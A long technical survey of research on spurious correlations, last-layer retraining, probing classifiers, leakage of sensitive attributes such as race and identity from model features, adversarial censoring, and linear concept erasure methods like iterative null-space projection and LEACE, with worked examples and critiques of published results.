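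Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds to judge how well a network learns features. ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network trained on a bigger version of ImageNet, reached 94% with only a new head trained on Waterbirds. Many of the bird species are classes in its original training data, which helps explain the result. Encoders had more to gain from further training on other datasets. On CelebA, for example, the best encoder without further training reached 88.3%, and the best one with it reached 92.2%.

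### Why the head gives the spurious feature so much weight

A spurious feature that is easy to learn weakens the training signal for the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this in *Complexity Matters* using strings of +1s and −1s. They made the core and spurious features functions of separate parts of each string, and could make either function harder to learn. Let λ be the share of training examples on which the two features agree. Once the network has learned the spurious feature, most examples have a low loss, and the gradient for the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) times its normal size. At 95% agreement, this factor is 0.19. With unlimited data, the networks still learned the core feature even at 99% agreement, but more slowly. With limited data, slower learning was associated with worse final performance.

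Learning the core feature didn't always displace the spurious one. One group of neurons responded to the core part of the string and another to the spurious part. When λ was about 0.6, the core feature gradually replaced the spurious one. At high λ, the spurious feature stayed readable, and the head kept large weights on it.

The loss function helps explain this. Suppose that the core neurons add γ_c to the score of the correct class, while the spurious neurons add γ_s when the features agree and subtract it when they don't. The average loss is

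λ·log(1 + e^(−γ_c − γ_s)) + (1 − λ)·log(1 + e^(−γ_c + γ_s))

With no core signal, the best γ_s is log(λ/(1 − λ)), or about 2.9 at 95% agreement. As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls towards half that value. Qiu and colleagues write that it goes to zero, but that doesn't follow from the formula. Training therefore favours keeping some weight on the spurious feature. This causes errors only on mismatched examples where γ_c is smaller than γ_s, such as an indistinct bird on a vivid background. When the head is retrained on balanced data, λ is one half and the best γ_s is zero.

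The scale of the features affects heads as it does probes trained with a penalty on large weights. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that a penalty on the sum of squared weights favors directions in which the features vary a lot. If the spurious feature varies five times as widely as the core feature, it can move the score equally far with a fifth of the weight and a twenty-fifth of the penalty. The head can then classify most examples by the spurious feature and fit the few exceptions using noise.

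Whitening, which rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes this preference. Without any group labels, it raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary linear probe on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Whitening treats core and spurious features alike, so it helps only when the spurious feature has the larger variance.

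### When ordinary training loses the core features

Retraining works only if the encoder keeps the core features in a form that a linear head can separate from the rest. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that this depends on which feature predicts the training labels more reliably. In their model, the label equals a core signal plus noise of size η_core, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of size η_spu. The predictor with the lowest training loss gives the core signal a share

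α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of the total weight. If the core noise is half the spurious noise, α is 4/5. If it is twice as large, α is 1/5.

The encoder in this model has room for only a few features, so it may merge the core and spurious signals. Suppose it learns a single feature that is one-fifth core and four-fifths spurious. A new head can scale that feature up to recover the core signal, but this also scales up the spurious noise. Ye and colleagues proved that when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after training the encoder for a long time and then fitting a new head is at most 1 + η_core²/η_spu² times the best possible. When the core noise is larger, they proved a lower bound on the error that can be far above the best possible.

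Waterbirds is a favourable case by this measure, because the bird always determines the label, while the background doesn't match the label 5% of the time. To make it harder, Ye and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, and worst-group accuracy after retraining the head fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. (They define groups by background alone, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.) The noisy labels used to fit the new head don't explain the drop, because features from ImageNet training alone gave 93.1% with the same labels. Ordinary training on Waterbirds had therefore made the encoder worse.

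One remedy for label noise is to freeze some of the pretrained features, chosen without looking at the labels, and train the rest normally. With a quarter of the features frozen, worst-group accuracy was 92.4%. On CelebA, the same label noise did less damage, and freezing features recovered less than a point.

Qiu and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for their two features, the opposite of this merging. But the features came from separate parts of the input, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not be true of real data. Recovering a feature by training a new head is much harder if the encoder has mixed it with others.

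### Training a representation that breaks the tie

Another approach is to change the encoder. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) propose *nuisance-randomized distillation* in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. The first of its two steps makes the nuisance variable n independent of the label y, either by generating new data or by weighting each example by p(y)/p(y | n). If the two kinds of bird were equally common and 95% of backgrounds matched the bird, each mismatched image would get a weight of 10 and each matched image a weight of about 0.53.

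The second step trains a representation to be as informative as possible about the label in the randomised data, while requiring that n add no information about the label once the representation is known.

This condition addresses a problem that can remain after balancing. If the two features from the earlier worked example, y − n and y + n, each have some added noise, their sum still cancels n. But if the first feature is noisier, the best head for balanced data gives more weight to the second, so some of n remains in the score. If n later becomes negatively correlated with y, this remainder pushes predictions the wrong way. A head retrained by deep feature reweighting could have this flaw.

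Puli and colleagues proved that a predictor satisfying the condition never does worse, on average, than guessing from the label frequencies, no matter how the relation between n and y changes. Predictors that violate it can do worse. The proof assumes that the label frequencies stay fixed and that birds and backgrounds are paired differently but look the same. The method also requires the values of n for the training data, whereas deep feature reweighting requires them only for a small held-out set.

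The condition holds automatically when n can be recovered exactly from the representation, because learning n separately then adds nothing. A probe that finds the background in such a representation therefore wouldn't show that the method had failed.

### What the balanced data contribute

Some later studies found that retraining the head helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data, which would make group labels unnecessary. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that neural collapse explained this. If the training features collapse to class means dominated by the majority groups, a new head might learn better from the features of new images.

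They found no sign of collapse on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI or CivilComments, even with more than three times the usual amount of training. They appear to have measured collapse before the final pooling step, since they count 100,352 values per image and a ResNet-50 head takes 2,048 as input. Variation across positions in the image could therefore hide some collapse in the pooled features.

Their second explanation has better support. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. A new head fitted at a given ratio had about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that ratio. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

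Methods that seem to work without group labels often balance the groups indirectly. One gives more weight to held-out examples on which the original network had low confidence in the correct class, and these come disproportionately from minority groups. Hill and colleagues conclude that retraining the last layer is an efficient way to use balanced data but has little effect of its own on spurious correlations.

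Retraining the head remains a strong method in 2026, but it is "sufficient", as in the title of the 2022 paper, only if the encoder has learned the core features in separable form and someone knows or can infer which correlation to break. Holstege and colleagues call last-layer methods "remarkably effective" but "sometimes insufficient", and found that whitening still improved deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds. Their main experiments and those of Hill and colleagues use ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small and old by current standards. The ConvNeXt results of Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the method works better with larger pretrained encoders. But these encoders also make it harder to tell whether an encoder learned the core features despite the spurious correlation or already had them from pretraining.

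## Race and identity recovered from models trained on other tasks

Anyone who can fit a new head to a frozen encoder can also fit one that predicts a private attribute. This matters for *model partitioning*, in which a phone runs the first part of a network and sends only the features to a server, which runs the rest. Part of its appeal is that the photograph never leaves the phone, but this protects people only if the features don't reveal the same private information.

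Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, treated probing as an attack on such a service. Their attacker sees the features of a new input but not the input itself, can run the encoder on other inputs, and has examples labelled with a sensitive attribute. That is enough to train a probe. Theirs was a small neural network with two hidden layers, reading the last layer before the head. They tested seven datasets:

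| Dataset | Task | Sensitive attribute | Majority guess | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 42.52% | 62.18% |
| FaceScrub | Gender | Identity (500 people) | 1.42% | 33.65% |
| Places365 | Indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 1.37% | 31.03% |
| Health records | Whether a mortality index is above zero | Age (nine ranges) | 16.00% | 32.52% |
| Twitter | Author's age | Author | 6.93% | 38.46% |
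| Yelp | Review score | Author | 15.88% | 33.09% |
| PIPA (photo albums) | Identity | Whether two heads come from one photo | 68.50% | 87.95% |

Song and Shmatikov call it *overlearning* when a model trained for a simple objective also learns to recognise sensitive attributes that are not part of that objective.

The gender classifiers had 64 features at this layer. A two-class head uses only one direction among them, which leaves 63 that could hold race or identity without affecting the answer. Song and Shmatikov didn't check which directions their probes used. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (2021) suggests that little about race reaches the output, since an ordinary gender classifier's scores on UTKFace were about as good as a random guess for telling white from non-white faces. But the paper also shows that a provider can deliberately train a gender classifier whose outputs predict race with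 an AUC of 0.89. Sending scores instead of features is therefore safer only if the provider can be trusted.

### What the label alone gives away

If the sensitive attribute correlates with the task label, a probe can beat majority guessing by inferring the attribute from the label. Song and Shmatikov address this with Cramér's V, which measures the association between two categorical variables from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). They report values between 0.033 and 0.149 for every dataset except PIPA, for which they give no value. Knowing the label would hardly help anyone guess the attribute when the association is this weak, so a successful probe must have used other information.

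Some of those values can't be right, though. Everyone in FaceScrub has one recorded gender, so identity completely determines the label and V should be 1. The formula is

V = √[ (χ²/N) / (min(r, c) − 1) ]

where r and c are the numbers of categories, N is the number of examples and χ² is the chi-squared statistic. When one variable determines another that has two values, χ²/N equals 1. With 2 genders and 500 people, the divisor should be 1. Using 499 instead gives 0.0448, and the paper reports 0.044. The same mistake with 365 scene types gives 0.0524, and the paper reports 0.052. It looks very much as if Song and Shmatikov used the larger number of categories where the formula requires the smaller.

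Their main results still hold. Knowing a two-valued label can at most double the accuracy of majority guessing, because the best guess for each value of the label can't be right on more examples than the most common category contains. The label alone could therefore give at most 2.84% accuracy on identity and 2.74% on scene type, and the probes got over 30%. For race, the correction raises V from 0.035 to about 0.07. An association of that size can add at most 3.5 points to majority guessing, but the probe added nearly 20. The health records result is doubtful because the corrected V is about 0.42, and the label alone might allow up to 32% accuracy on age, almost exactly what the probe achieved.

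Two of the inferred attributes are finer-grained versions of the training labels, although Song and Shmatikov write that they are not. Scene type subdivides "indoor" and "outdoor", and identity subdivides gender. Recovering these attributes resembles Yang and colleagues' recovery of ten classes from a network trained on five. Race recovered from a gender classifier is a clearer example of a nuisance variable.

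### Did the gender classifiers learn about race?

Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then probed the classifiers' features to predict whether a face was white, Black, Asian or Indian. The probe's accuracy was 61.95% for the classifier trained only on white faces, 61.99% for Black, 60.85% for Asian and 60.81% for Indian. Training on all races had given 62.18%, so leaving the other races out made almost no difference.

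This matters for privacy because a company can't keep race out of its features by training on only one race, and the standard methods for hiding an attribute need training examples that vary in it. But it is questionable to say that the encoder "learned" race, since an encoder that has seen only one race has had no chance to learn what distinguishes it from others. It may just pass on skin tone and other visible detail, which the probe then learns to associate with race from its own labelled examples.

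Song and Shmatikov didn't run the same probe on an encoder with random weights as a control, so their table doesn't show how much of the 62% for race an untrained encoder would have provided. They did compare a gender classifier with its own random initialization, but only by measuring how similar the features were. Untrained features can be surprisingly good. Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers of a small image network cut a linear probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on an untrained network for molecules came within 0.036 of those on the trained one for every property. For drug-likeness, they scored 0.581, against 0.586 for the trained network.

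Song and Shmatikov's second experiment comes closer to a control. They kept the early layers of each trained network, added new ones, and retrained the result to predict the sensitive attribute from a dataset 2% to 10% the size of the original. They compared this with training a network from scratch on the same small dataset. Starting from the gender classifier improved identity prediction by 7 to 15 points and race prediction by 0.25 to 4.7 points. (Song and Shmatikov state that the reused networks always did better, but on the health records the reused networks did worse in three of five comparisons.) So training on gender does seem to teach a network something useful for telling people apart, but there is little evidence that it teaches much about race.

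The scene result is also harder to interpret because the encoder's convolutional layers were pretrained on ImageNet. The encoder may have been able to distinguish kitchens from bedrooms before it was trained on the indoor/outdoor task.

### Two ways to censor features

*Censoring* means training an encoder so that its features support the task but not the prediction of a chosen attribute s. The adversarial version is a min-max game:

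min over encoder and head, max over D, of E[ γ·log p_D(s | h) − log p(y | h) ]

D is the adversary, a second classifier that predicts s from the features h, and γ sets the balance between hiding s and predicting the label. The encoder and the adversary train against each other, as in the independence cross-entropy used with invertible networks. In that method, however, the adversary predicts the task label from the outputs that the head ignores.

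The other version penalises information directly:

maximise I(h; y) − β·I(h; x) − λ·I(h; s)

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so the method uses bounds. Because the features depend on s only through the input x,

I(h; s) = I(h; x) − I(h; x | s)

The encoder adds noise to its features, and one penalty limits how much information they can contain about the input. A decoder has to reconstruct the input from both the features and the attribute, so features that repeat the attribute incur the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

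Song and Shmatikov tried censoring features with an adversary and with an information penalty, then trained a new probe on the censored features. Each cell below gives accuracy without censoring, with the adversary, and with the penalty, in that order.

| Dataset | Main task | Sensitive attribute | Majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 90.38 → 90.15 / 88.15% | 62.18 → 53.28 / 53.30% | 42.52% |
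| FaceScrub | 98.77 → 97.90 / 97.66% | 33.65 → 30.23 / 10.61% | 1.42% |
| Places365 | 91.41 → 90.84 / 89.82% | 31.03 → 12.56 / 2.29% | 1.37% |
| PIPA | 77.34 → 52.02 / 29.64% | 87.95 → 69.96 / 82.02% | 68.50% |

On Twitter, where the adversary was the only censoring method tested, censoring lowered performance on the main task by 18 points and recovery of the author by only 4. Strengthening the adversary's term didn't reliably help. On FaceScrub and Twitter it damaged the main task for little gain in privacy, and on UTKFace and Yelp it made the attribute easier to recover.

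Song and Shmatikov conclude that censored models either fail at their task or still leak, and that overlearning is "intrinsic for some tasks". Their table contains a fairly good counterexample. The information penalty reduced recovery of scene type to 2.29%, which is less than the label alone might allow, while the main task lost only 1.6 points. On PIPA, by contrast, the same penalty removed most of the model's ability to identify people and still left the sensitive attribute recoverable.

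They also found that transforming the censored features before probing them raised recovery further. For race on UTKFace, probe accuracy after adversarial censoring went back up from 53.3% to 59.4%. By the data processing inequality, the censored features must already have contained this information, in a form that the first probe failed to use.

### An adversary at chance and a probe that succeeds

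Elazar and Goldberg (2018) had already found this problem in text encoders in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks to predict from tweets either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The sensitive attributes were race, gender and age, each reduced to two categories. Race was unusually easy to predict from this text because the race labels came partly from the words themselves, with dialect as a proxy. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that the task label gave no clue to the attribute and guessing would be right half the time.

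During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there, which looks like complete success. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data:

| Task | Attribute | New classifier, no censoring | New classifier, after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
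| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The new classifier was no larger than the adversary and had no more data, but it was trained on a fixed encoder. An adversary is trained on an encoder that changes at every step, and the encoder only needs to produce features from which the adversary's current weights can't predict race. On tweets that neither network had seen, the new classifier did even better, recovering race with 59.7% accuracy.

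Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier weights on the adversarial term and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but ten made the main task impossible to learn, and no setting removed the attribute completely. Rare words seem to be part of the reason. Tweets that the new classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than the others, and such words may get too few updates during training for the adversary to remove the attribute from their representations.

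A probe's failure to recover an attribute shows only that this particular probe can't recover it. An adversary is an especially unreliable probe because the encoder was trained to defeat it. Song and Shmatikov found much more leakage than an earlier study of adversarial censoring did, and they attributed the difference to that study's use of logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the adversary itself.

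Elazar and Goldberg also give better evidence that training can *increase* the information an encoder holds about an attribute. When they made race correlate with sentiment in the encoder's training data, recovery of race rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. They still trained and tested the probe on balanced data, so it couldn't have gained by guessing race from sentiment.

### A proof about some attribute, but not a chosen one

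Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, object that the claim of intrinsic overlearning generalises from experiments on one sensitive attribute and a small set of censoring methods. They ask instead whether features can support a task and reveal *nothing else*. Any useful features must reveal whatever the label itself reveals, which they call fundamental leakage. They count only what comes on top of it:

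leakage of s = log₂( accuracy of the best guess from h and y / accuracy of the best guess from y )

If no input completely rules out any label, then whenever features have more than γ bits of information about the task, the leakage of at least one attribute must also exceed γ. This has been proved for every architecture and training method.

The theorem guarantees only that some attribute leaks, which could be an odd combination of properties that nobody has a name for. It doesn't imply that a gender classifier has to reveal race. The theorem also doesn't apply if the input determines the label with certainty, because the phone could then work out the label and send only that.

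Stadler and colleagues trained networks to predict face attributes such as "smiling" and tested which other attributes a classifier could infer from the networks' features. For every task, the features helped infer at least one other attribute more than they helped with the task itself. When the researchers censored the attribute that leaked most, another leaked in its place. Hiding a particular attribute is therefore sometimes feasible, but a company that hides race may still expose other attributes.

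### Leakage from current embeddings

Recent studies mostly examine embeddings, the features that a large pretrained encoder produces for reuse in many tasks. Finding personal attributes in embeddings is less surprising than finding them in the features of a small gender classifier, but far more systems now store and share embeddings.

In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied face-recognition embeddings, which reveal gender and ethnicity even though the network was trained only to identify people. Censoring can't make features that perfectly identify everyone independent of gender, because a person's identity fixes their recorded gender. Öztürk and colleagues therefore measured leakage on people absent from the attacker's data, and reported the result of the most successful of four kinds of attacker. With gender recovery held to 52.5%, against 50% for guessing, their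 method correctly accepted 82.4% of same-person pairs, compared with 76.7% for the best of ten earlier methods. They too found that the classifier used in training can perform at chance while one trained later succeeds.

The result was more fragile for a model that summarises hospital records. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B against an adversary that predicted the patient's recorded race from the model's features for the last word-piece of the prompt. A probe trained later on those features was 20.3% accurate, close to the 20% expected by chance with five equally common groups. A probe on the *average* of the same model's features over the whole prompt reached about 32%. The improvement at the last position was also small, because a probe there reached only 23% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 800 more training steps brought the adversarially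 trained model back to about that level. A classifier guessed race from the model's written summaries with 29.9% accuracy, and from doctors' summaries with 29.8%.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a comparison with the label can also miss leakage. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. After linear erasure, an attack on the embeddings reached only 0.804, so the embeddings seemed to add nothing. But among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis can't help predict the tube, the AUC was still 0.771. Erasure had disrupted the part of the signal that came through the diagnosis and left much of the rest. In the same kind of test on celebrity photographs with four widely used image encoders, the within-group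 AUC after erasure averaged between 0.86 and 0.90.

Brain scans and audio give similar results. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), a classifier recovered sex from five models' embeddings with 68% to 95% balanced accuracy on people it hadn't trained on. The models whose embeddings revealed least about sex were not always the ones that best prevented re-identification. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2026) studied encoders meant for sounds such as alarms and coughs. Given one two-second clip of each of five speakers, a linear probe identified the speaker of new clips 43% to 72% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The study used only 100 clips, and its gender probe was trained and tested on the same speakers, so one encoder's perfect score may come from recognising their voices rather than their gender.

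### What a company can disclose

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to state the purposes for which they collect personal data and, as Song and Shmatikov describe it, to get consent for them. Because of overlearning, a company that states in good faith that it is training a gender classifier might end up with an encoder that someone can adapt to recognise individuals, even after the company deletes the training photographs. Song and Shmatikov argue that learning can't be a regulated purpose because no one can list everything a model has learned, so regulators should concentrate on how people apply models.

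The first half of this is convincing, and Stadler and colleagues' theorem strengthens it, because some leaking attribute will generally be missing from any list. But a company doesn't need a complete list to find out whether its features reveal race. Stadler and colleagues suggest that providers test the attributes they consider especially sensitive and tell people the results, at least for what the task label itself gives away. Probes suit this as long as the provider tests the exact features it will store or send, uses several kinds of classifier trained after the encoder is finished, and reports a negative result as a failure of those classifiers to recover the attribute.

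## Sentence classifiers, unneeded grammar and the erasure test

A probe can recover a property even when the training data gave the network no reason to learn it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Two dogs slept on the porch" implies that animals were asleep, but not that the dogs were old.

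### Training on a single tense

Ravichander and colleagues took the MultiNLI dataset and kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense can't help a classifier choose between the three answers in this subset, because it is the same in every pair. They built similar subsets with only singular subjects and only singular objects. Of the 392,702 training pairs, 69,652 were in the past-tense subset, 102,452 in the singular-subject subset and 43,178 in the singular-object subset. For comparison, they drew random samples of the same sizes from the full data, in which tense and number varied.

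They trained four kinds of sentence encoder on each set, froze them, and trained a small neural probe on sentences with both values of the property. The words that carry the property in the probe's test sentences did not occur in its training sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising words. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one encoder, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions and averages its internal states.

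| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property fixed | Random starting vectors, property varied | Random starting vectors, property fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Fixing the property made almost no difference. With pretrained word vectors, the largest drop for any of the four encoders was 2.6 points. The word vectors mattered much more. When the encoders started from random vectors and learned everything from the inference task, accuracy was only 61% to 71%, still well above guessing.

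A high probe score is therefore poor evidence that the training task required a property. The experiment doesn't rule out that the ordinary networks used tense when it varied. The control is also slightly imperfect, because Ravichander and colleagues used a parser to find the past-tense sentences, and the resulting labels matched an existing set only 89% of the time. Some sentences in other tenses probably remained. And as with Song and Shmatikov's single-race gender classifiers, the encoder may be passing on details from which the property can be computed by the probe.

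An artificial task avoids both problems. Its inputs are pairs of strings made from the letters a, b and c, and the right answer is "entailed" if both strings begin with the same letter. In one version, Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe still predicted well above chance whether a string contained a c. Encoders with fewer hidden units kept less of this information, while larger probes did not reliably recover more. This suggests that an encoder with spare capacity keeps irrelevant details because training puts little pressure on it to remove them.

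### Control tasks and conditional probing

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorising. In a *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, and another scores 95% and 70%. The second probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 25 points instead of 5, so its accuracy is better evidence about what the features encode.

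Selectivity wouldn't change the reading of the tense experiment, which already kept the probe from memorising words. A more relevant question is how much the sentence encoder added to the word vectors it started from. Conditional probing measures this kind of gain. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, explains why it works better than simply comparing two scores. Let the baseline B be a word's vector without its context. It is enough to predict 75% of the parts of speech in an example sentence, but it can't tell "record" the noun from "record" the verb. Now take features R that encode the part of speech only where it differs from the word's usual one, and are zero everywhere else. A probe on R alone scores 25%, so a simple comparison gives

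Perf(R) − Perf(B) = 25% − 75% = −50 points

Conditional probing gives the probe both R and B:

Perf(R and B) − Perf(B) = 100% − 75% = 25 points

The simple comparison makes R look worse than useless, even though R contains exactly the information that requires context. In terms of usable information, the gain is

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)

where H_V is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family V can reach when it predicts Y from the listed variables. The family must include probes that ignore some of their inputs, so adding R can't make the best loss worse.

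Hewitt is openly unconcerned with whether the network uses what a probe extracts. People adapt large networks to many new tasks, so it is useful to know what is easy to extract from them, even if the original outputs don't depend on it. That is a good reason to probe a general-purpose encoder, but knowing what is easy to extract doesn't explain why a particular classifier gave a particular answer.

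### How much of the features a property explains

Probe accuracies for different properties are also hard to compare. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary probe on the speech model wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. The higher accuracy for speaker doesn't by itself show that the features are mostly about the speaker.

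They then reversed the direction with an *encoding probe*, a linear regression that predicts the features from a list of known properties, such as the speaker, the speech sound and the pitch. They removed one group of properties at a time, refitted the regression, and measured how much less of the variance in the features it explained. Removing the speech sounds caused a larger drop than removing the speaker. In a version of the model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from the top layers, but the sounds accounted for almost none of the variance there.

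The regression includes all the properties together, so each is credited only with what the others can't explain. Shen and colleagues used this to test the old worry that probes for grammar succeed only because they rely on words that usually play one grammatical role. Grammatical properties still improved the prediction of BERT's and wav2vec2's features when the regression already included word vectors, so words alone don't account for all the grammatical information in those features.

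So a property can be easy to decode and still make up very little of the representation, like the subclasses that can still be decoded after neural collapse. But the size of a property's contribution depends partly on how many numbers describe it, and a small contribution can still have a large influence, because a head with large weights can depend heavily on a direction in which the features barely vary. Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational, so it can't show what the model uses either.

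### The erasure test

A more direct approach is to remove the property from the features and see whether the model gets worse at its task. The usual way to remove it has been *iterative null-space projection*, from *Null It Out* (2020). Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, describe the whole test:

1. Compute the features of examples for which the property is known.
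2. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
3. Project the features onto the null space of the probe (not of the head). This removes every direction that the probe reads.
4. Train a new probe on what is left and project again. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.
5. Pass the projected features through the rest of the model, without retraining it, and measure the change in accuracy on the main task.
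6. Remove the same number of randomly chosen directions from the original features and measure the change again. If erasing the property does much more damage, conclude that the model was using it.

After n rounds the features are

h′ = (I − R₁ − … − R_n)h

where R_i is the projector onto the row space of the i-th probe. For a single probe with weights w of length one, R₁ = wwᵀ.

Take features h = (1, 2) and a probe with weights w = (0.6, 0.8). The probe's score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so the projection subtracts 2.2 times w:

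h′ = (1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24)

The probe's score for h′ is zero, as it would be for any other input after the projection. A head with weights (0.8, −0.6) gives −0.4 before and after the projection, so the test gives no evidence that this head uses the property. The score from a head with weights (1, 0) changes from 1 to −0.32. If the sign of the score determines the prediction, the prediction changes, which suggests that this head does use the property.

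Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this test to BERT in 2021 under the name *amnesic probing*. BERT learns to fill in missing words, so they measured how much worse it became at that task when they erased properties such as part of speech. Their main finding was that a probe's accuracy on a property doesn't generally predict how much worse the model does without it.

### Linear erasure with the smallest change

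*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that a property is linearly erased, meaning no linear probe can predict it better than a constant guess, if and only if the average features are the same for every value of the property. "Better" here means a lower loss, for any loss convex in the probe's scores, including cross-entropy.

Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average score is then the same for every value of the property. If the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality says that scores that vary around their average never have a lower expected loss than the average itself. The probe therefore does at least as well by giving every input that average score, which is a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the standard loss.

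Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the features least, measured by average squared distance, among all transformations that multiply by a matrix and add a constant. For a property with two values it reduces to

h′ = h − a(h)·δ, where a(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here δ is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Each example moves along δ by an amount that depends on its features, and both averages end up at μ. This requires no training, and erasing a property with k values removes at most k − 1 directions.

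When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 of the model's 768 dimensions, and a probe could still do better than guessing. LEACE removed only 17. The two methods also gave different results for where in the network part of speech matters. Iterative projection did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. The LEACE result is easier to interpret because the control removed 18 random directions, which is a fair match for 17 but not for 360. Linear probes read part of speech best at earlier layers, so the LEACE result supports the conclusion of amnesic probing that decodability is a poor guide to importance.

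Belrose and colleagues then erased part of speech before every layer of several larger language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older closed-form method that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24. That increase is about two and a half times as large, so the apparent importance of part of speech depended on the erasure method.

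They probably overstate the case in calling this strong evidence that language models rely on part of speech. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, LEACE raised the loss to 3.20 bits, but a model that used only the frequency of each word-piece, and no context, would get 2.66. Losing part of speech alone shouldn't make a model worse than that. The erased directions presumably also held other information, such as which word it was, and erasing random directions doesn't control for this.

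### Probes that read the task instead of the property

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) makes a more basic objection to erasure by probe. The projection removes whatever features the probe uses, and some of these may belong to the main task.

Suppose the first feature holds a person's profession, the main task, and the second holds gender, which we want to erase. Gender is the sign of the second feature, so the ideal probe has weights (0, 1). The examples closest to its boundary are (0.75, 1) and (−0.75, −1), and two others are further out at (−0.75, 3) and (0.75, −3). The ideal probe classifies all four correctly, and its *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, is 1. The tilted probe (0.6, 0.8) also classifies all four correctly, but its margin is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.25. Training for the largest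 margin therefore produces the tilted probe, even though it is no more accurate. Logistic regression tends towards the same solution if it trains for long enough on separable data.

This is the probe from the worked projection. A head with weights (1, 0) has a score that depends only on profession. After the projection, its score for features (m, g) is 0.64m − 0.48g. For (1, 2) the score falls from 1 to −0.32, so the head now gets the profession wrong because of the person's gender. Someone relying on the erasure test would conclude that the head had been using gender, when the projection introduced that dependence.

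Kumar and colleagues proved that the largest-margin probe always tilts like this if the task features separate the examples nearest the ideal probe's boundary. The first projection then either mixes the two kinds of feature or, if the probe uses only task features, damages those and leaves the property untouched. Later projections can't undo the damage, and enough of them can shrink the features to zero. The proof assumes a fixed encoder that stores the task and the property in separate features, a separation that should make erasure easy.

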